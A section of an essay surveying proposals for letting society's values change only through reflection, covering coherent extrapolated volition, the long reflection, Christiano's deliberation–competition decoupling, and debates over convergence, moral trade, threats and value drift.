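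## Letting values change only through reflection

A society could try to control what causes its values to change instead of fixing its values or rules. Three proposals take this approach. They would let values change when people learn something or think harder, but aim to stop competition, propaganda and chance from deciding the outcome. All three use reflective endorsement as their standard.

### Acting on what people would want

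In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), Yudkowsky proposed building an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had matured further in one another's company. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who gives him box B is doing what he would have asked for if he had known, and Fred would agree once told. It is much harder to work out what he would want after a century of thinking about whether diamonds matter, and he might not recognise the answer as his own.

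Yudkowsky therefore wanted the system to act only where its predictions were fairly certain and people's extrapolated wishes largely agreed. He also thought blocking an action should require less agreement than taking it.

Suppose someone had built such a system in 1700. Unlike the governments of the day, it would have counted the wishes of slaves. If slave owners would have turned against slavery on reflection, the system would have ended it. But if a large enough minority would still have defended slavery, their disagreement might have stopped the system from ending it.

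The proposal needs a way to give an AI system this goal and a way to predict people's reflection without distorting it. It also needs their extrapolated wishes to agree on something. Nobody has to actually reflect, so people could end up living under conclusions they never reached. Yudkowsky meant the system only as a first step, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace with something else.

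### Reflecting first and acting later

MacAskill and Toby Ord, another philosopher, propose that people do the reflecting themselves. In their "long reflection", humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe, then debates what is worth wanting, and only then takes steps it can't reverse, such as settling other stars. Ord suggested centuries or more for this. The figure in the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes, is perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million. The plan works only if humanity stays safe for that long, everyone who could take an irreversible step holds off, and people spend the time thinking.

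MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he uses "viatopia" for a state of society that is on track for a near-best future. A society could aim for viatopia before it knows what that future looks like. His provisional list of conditions includes a very low risk of catastrophe, a wide range of options and debates in which better arguments win over time. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of an interview, reports that he compares the idea to the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for making decisions and left room to experiment. But the convention also protected slave imports for twenty years, which shows that the people who design a process can build their own interests into it.

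### Letting AI systems do the competing

In 2021, Christiano proposed decoupling deliberation from competition. He imagines two rivals, Alice and Bob. They could stop competing while they work out what they want, but the truce would have to cover economic growth as well as war, since either could use new factories to gain an advantage later. Instead, they could have AI systems earn money, fight and keep them safe while they deliberate. Once Alice and Bob had made up their minds, they would tell the AI systems how to use the influence those systems had gained. The proposal extends his strategy-stealing argument.

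The scheme needs AI systems that do what their owners want, compete as well as any others and shield their owners from that competition. It is especially hard to protect them from persuasion. Alice can learn from Bob only by listening to him, and Bob may choose his words to win her over. Each then has a reason to become cleverer faster than the other, although both would rather take their time. They could reflect separately, but they would learn less, and neither would know whether the other had turned hostile.

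Waiting can also make compromise harder. At the start, neither side knows which will end up stronger, so both have reason to promise to treat the loser well. Once one side knows it has won, it has much less reason to promise anything. Christiano suggests that they could agree early not to look at the result of the contest until they have reached a fuller agreement, though he calls such ideas pretty weird.

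### Whether people reason well without competition

The cryptographer Wei Dai asked Christiano whether people had learned to deliberate well only because competition rewarded it. He argued that modern standards of evidence came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because Europeans conquered other societies, or because those societies wanted to avoid conquest or live as well as Europeans did. Without such pressure, the standards might decay. Dai thinks people adopt beliefs partly to send signals to others, as they do when choosing clothes, so standards of reasoning can drift as fashions do. He thought this was already happening, and mentioned people close to him who were certain that the 2020 US election had been stolen.

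Christiano agreed that if AI systems protect everyone's wealth, a community with absurd beliefs will keep its share, and others can only wait for its members to reconsider. But he thought careful people could discipline themselves by noticing which of their choices would lose out in open competition and asking whether they still approve of them. He also thought countries could keep competing to be good places to live. He saw little evidence that societies become permanently worse at reasoning. Dai replied that such evidence would be hard to get, since nobody can see far into the future.

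Dai thought that failures of deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value, while Christiano guessed that the loss would be about 20 per cent, half of it from mistakes that the wisest people now alive could avoid. Christiano worried mainly that people would make a poor view permanent before they had a chance to abandon it, so he favoured restricting some kinds of binding commitment.

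Dai's argument is stronger for beliefs about facts than for values. An army with false beliefs about artillery soon loses, but Britain turned against slavery while slave-grown sugar was outselling free-grown sugar. Still, moral reflection often depends on factual beliefs, as Aristotle's defence of slavery did, so a society that stopped checking its factual beliefs would probably reason badly about morality too.

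*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises a similar concern, that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people are currently too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies. It says that they are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad, and that correcting these flaws would take a long time and might not work. If so, a long reflection would have to begin by improving the people doing the reflecting, who would have to judge their own progress.

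### Whether a long reflection needs a world government

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), Hanson objects that a long reflection would need a world government strong enough to suppress change. If one group left for another star or redesigned its children's minds, it could settle a question everyone else was still discussing. The government would have to prevent this everywhere, perhaps for longer than any state has lasted, and it would be well placed to influence what people concluded.

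Defenders reply that the pause would be short compared with the time at stake. Christiano estimated that each year of delay in settling space would reduce the future's value by about a billionth. Reflecting for 10,000 years would therefore lose 0.001 per cent of that value, and reflecting for a million years 0.1 per cent, so even a slight improvement in what people decided would be worth the wait. But this doesn't answer Hanson's point about government. If there were a 1 per cent chance that the government would never give up its power and would waste the whole future, the expected loss would be ten times the loss from a million-year delay.

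Defenders also reply that a stable society could study drift before allowing it. For example, a few communities could try a new way of raising children, and everyone else could see the results before deciding whether to do the same. Such trials might supply some of the feedback that Hanson says moral reform lacks, but they would still need a standard of success other than the children's own approval.

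*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* attributes the dispute to a difference in values. On this account, Hanson would accept that a long reflection makes the future more likely to be good by present values, but he isn't trying to bring about such a future. This doesn't answer his objection, because people who care deeply about present values also have reason to fear a world government they can't remove. The explanation also fits his later writing less well, since he now mourns parts of his culture that he expects drift to destroy.

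### Whether reflection would lead people to agree

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good and then act on it. Some readers of early drafts thought they would, and expected that even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this kind of agreement is unlikely.

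People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for nearly any aim. Some agreement also comes from pressure. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Past moral progress doesn't guarantee more, because much of it came from people who protested on their own behalf. Chickens can't protest, and developers could design digital minds that never complain.

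People have also done very little reflecting so far, and more of it could drive them apart. A note to *Convergence and Compromise* models reflection as a random walk. If everyone's views start in the same place and change in random steps, the average distance between any two people's views grows with the square root of time. After 10,000 times as much reflection, their views would be 100 times as far apart on average. But if good arguments pull everyone towards the same view, the steps aren't random, and people's views can stay close together however long they reflect.

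If moral realism is true, there might be such a pull. But the truth could seem alien, and people might not act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people who like their present lives have a reason not to find out what is wrong. If it doesn't, they can learn the truth and carry on as before, like people who think they should give more to charity but don't. Even a very wise adviser might not have time to explain the truth. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

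If anti-realism is true, the correct view for each person might be the one she would hold after ideal reflection, but people may disagree about what ideal reflection is. Two people who came to want as much happiness as possible could still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

Some commenters objected that, after reflection, they would also want other people to get what those people want. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that people may change enormously as they reflect, so the commenters are like a six-year-old who is sure that she and a classmate will be best friends forever. This is a fair warning about predicting one's distant self, but the objection only requires that some concern for people with different tastes survive. Even successors who gave our wishes a tenth of the weight of their own would leave us a lot.

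Great wealth might make people more generous once they had everything they wanted for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse find little sign of this among billionaires, who could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth and give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent. However, billionaires reinvest most of their income, and may give away 20 to 50 per cent of the rest. Future people might also always want more for themselves, such as more galaxies to collect.

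Some people see signs of convergence in AI. In *Dialogue*, a conversation involving an AI researcher known as davidad, one participant proposes that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models went from copying human values to understanding what it means to be good. If different models have found the same concept, that is some evidence that values tend to converge on one view. But the models learned from much the same human writing, and their developers trained them towards similar standards of behaviour, so they could agree even if those standards are wrong.

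Even people who would agree on reflection might never get to act on that agreement. They could die out, or competition could shape the future before people chose what they wanted. A false idea could spread because it is catchy and discourages doubt, or an early decision could permanently rule out the best futures.

### Trade between people with different values

People who disagree may still be able to trade. Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops dropping litter, both think the world has improved. On a larger scale, people who want a pleasant, familiar society could keep the Milky Way, and people who want as much happiness as possible could take all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, and AI might make their agreement impossible to break. *Better Futures discussion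 thread with Fin Moorhouse* raises the possibility of a similar bargain between people who want the future to stay recognisably human and people who want radically different successors.

Trade helps less when both sides want to fill the whole universe with their own ideal, because every galaxy one side gains is lost to the other. They could look for a use of resources that suits both, such as societies that are blissful and free. But if each side starts with half the resources, even a perfect mixture would give each only twice what it could have had alone. Two groups that each want everyone to worship their own god might gain less than that.

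Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a kind of trade that could achieve much more in large groups. Suppose a million people own a galaxy each. Each person would most like to fill it with copies of himself, which nobody else cares about. Everyone also values galaxies full of other happy people, but only a thousandth as much, so the table values a galaxy of one's own copies at 1,000 and a galaxy of other happy people at 1.

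| What people do with their galaxies | Value |
|---|---|
| Everyone makes copies of himself | 1,000 to each person |
| Everyone creates other happy people | 1,000,000 to each person |
| One person makes copies of himself and the rest create other happy people | 1,000,999 to that one person |

Everyone gains a thousandfold if they all spend their resources on the good they share, even though each person is almost entirely selfish. With fewer than a thousand people, they would do better to make copies. But each person does slightly better by leaving the shared good to everyone else, as the last row shows. Governments deal with this problem through taxes, and Forethought thinks taxation remains the best available solution. It therefore favours spreading power widely under governments that can collect taxes.

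Voluntary contracts would be fragile. If everyone has to sign, one refusal ruins the deal. If 90 per cent is enough, each person can hope that the others will sign without him. Someone who expected a contract might even make himself stop valuing the shared good so that nobody would ask him to contribute. If everyone chose this deliberate value drift, nobody would still want the good.

The argument also assumes that people will shift their spending towards doing good when it becomes cheaper. But many people now seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much each pound achieves. People could also unite behind a bad aim, such as punishing wrongdoers far too harshly.

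### How threats could undo the gains

People who can bargain can also threaten. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her what she wants. If he gives in, she may use his resources for things he thinks worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, animals suffer only because he cared about them.

Even rare threats could do enormous damage. Suppose people use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats and use the rest as well as possible. If good and bad uses count equally, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98 per cent of the maximum. If bad uses count a hundred times as much as good ones, it is worth 99 − 100 = −1 per cent, which is worse than an empty universe.

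People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Existing laws ban some kinds of blackmail, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think threats may be very hard to define objectively. They also aren't sure every group would accept a system that reliably prevented threats.

A reader of *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Forethought's summary of the essay, asked whether threats would still be a problem if moral realism were true, since more intelligent people should be better at judging how confident to be in their moral views. Threats could still be a problem, because Alice may know that the animals' suffering would be bad and want Bob's resources anyway.

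In the same summary, MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5 to 10 per cent of the best possible value. In *What We Owe the Future*, he had put the figure below 1 per cent. He thinks the most likely route to a near-best future is for some people to reach the right values and trade with the rest.

### Telling reflection from drift

Anyone who accepts only changes in values that come from reflection must be able to recognise those changes. A change that follows a blow to the head is easy to rule out. But even careful thinkers can reach different conclusions because they had different starting points or heard the same arguments in a different order.

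Two hypothetical sisters both believe it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small benefit, and both buy cheap eggs. The elder learns how caged hens live, stops buying the eggs and comes to think that suffering matters whoever feels it. She later reads that morality is an agreement among people who can keep promises to one another, and rejects this theory because it leaves out hens. The younger reads the theory first and finds it explains a good deal about fairness. When she learns about the hens, she is sorry for them but decides she owes them nothing. Both have heard the same facts and arguments in a different order, nobody has deceived them, and each approves of how she reached her view.

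A realist can say that at least one sister is mistaken, but neither sister can tell whether she is mistaken by checking that she reflected. An anti-realist may have to say that each is right by her own standards. On either view, the difference between them isn't purely random drift, because each had a reason at every step, but it still comes from what each happened to read first.

One test is to repeat the reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that advanced AI would let each person run billions of simulated reflections with different starting points and methods. If nearly all of the younger sister's simulated selves reached her view whichever argument they heard first, the order wouldn't explain it. If half of them reached her sister's view, she would have good reason to hold hers less firmly. But agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks, because all the simulated selves could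 share a bias.

Another test is to look for influences unrelated to whether an argument is good. Parfit's nobleman could ask whether the case against small plots would have convinced him if he had never had an income from the estates. If Hanson is right that the conscious mind works like a press secretary, the nobleman can't trust his answer. A simulated version of him that had never owned land might give a better one.

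Neither test settles what to do when reflection leads to different conclusions. The younger sister could stop at the last point where most of her simulated selves still agreed, or she could give some weight to each conclusion, much as Pettigrew gives weight to a person's different selves. She would also have to decide how much to trust intuitions over simple theories, and how far she was willing to move from her present values. These decisions also depend on her values, and the standards she uses to make them can drift. She has to begin with the standards she has now, as Yudkowsky's chain of inheritance from present "metamorals" implies.

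A society could have several groups reflect separately and put off irreversible decisions until they had compared their conclusions. If the groups agreed, that would be better evidence that they were right than if everyone had taken part in the same debate. But separated groups couldn't correct one another's mistakes, and after a few generations they might disagree about which arguments are good.
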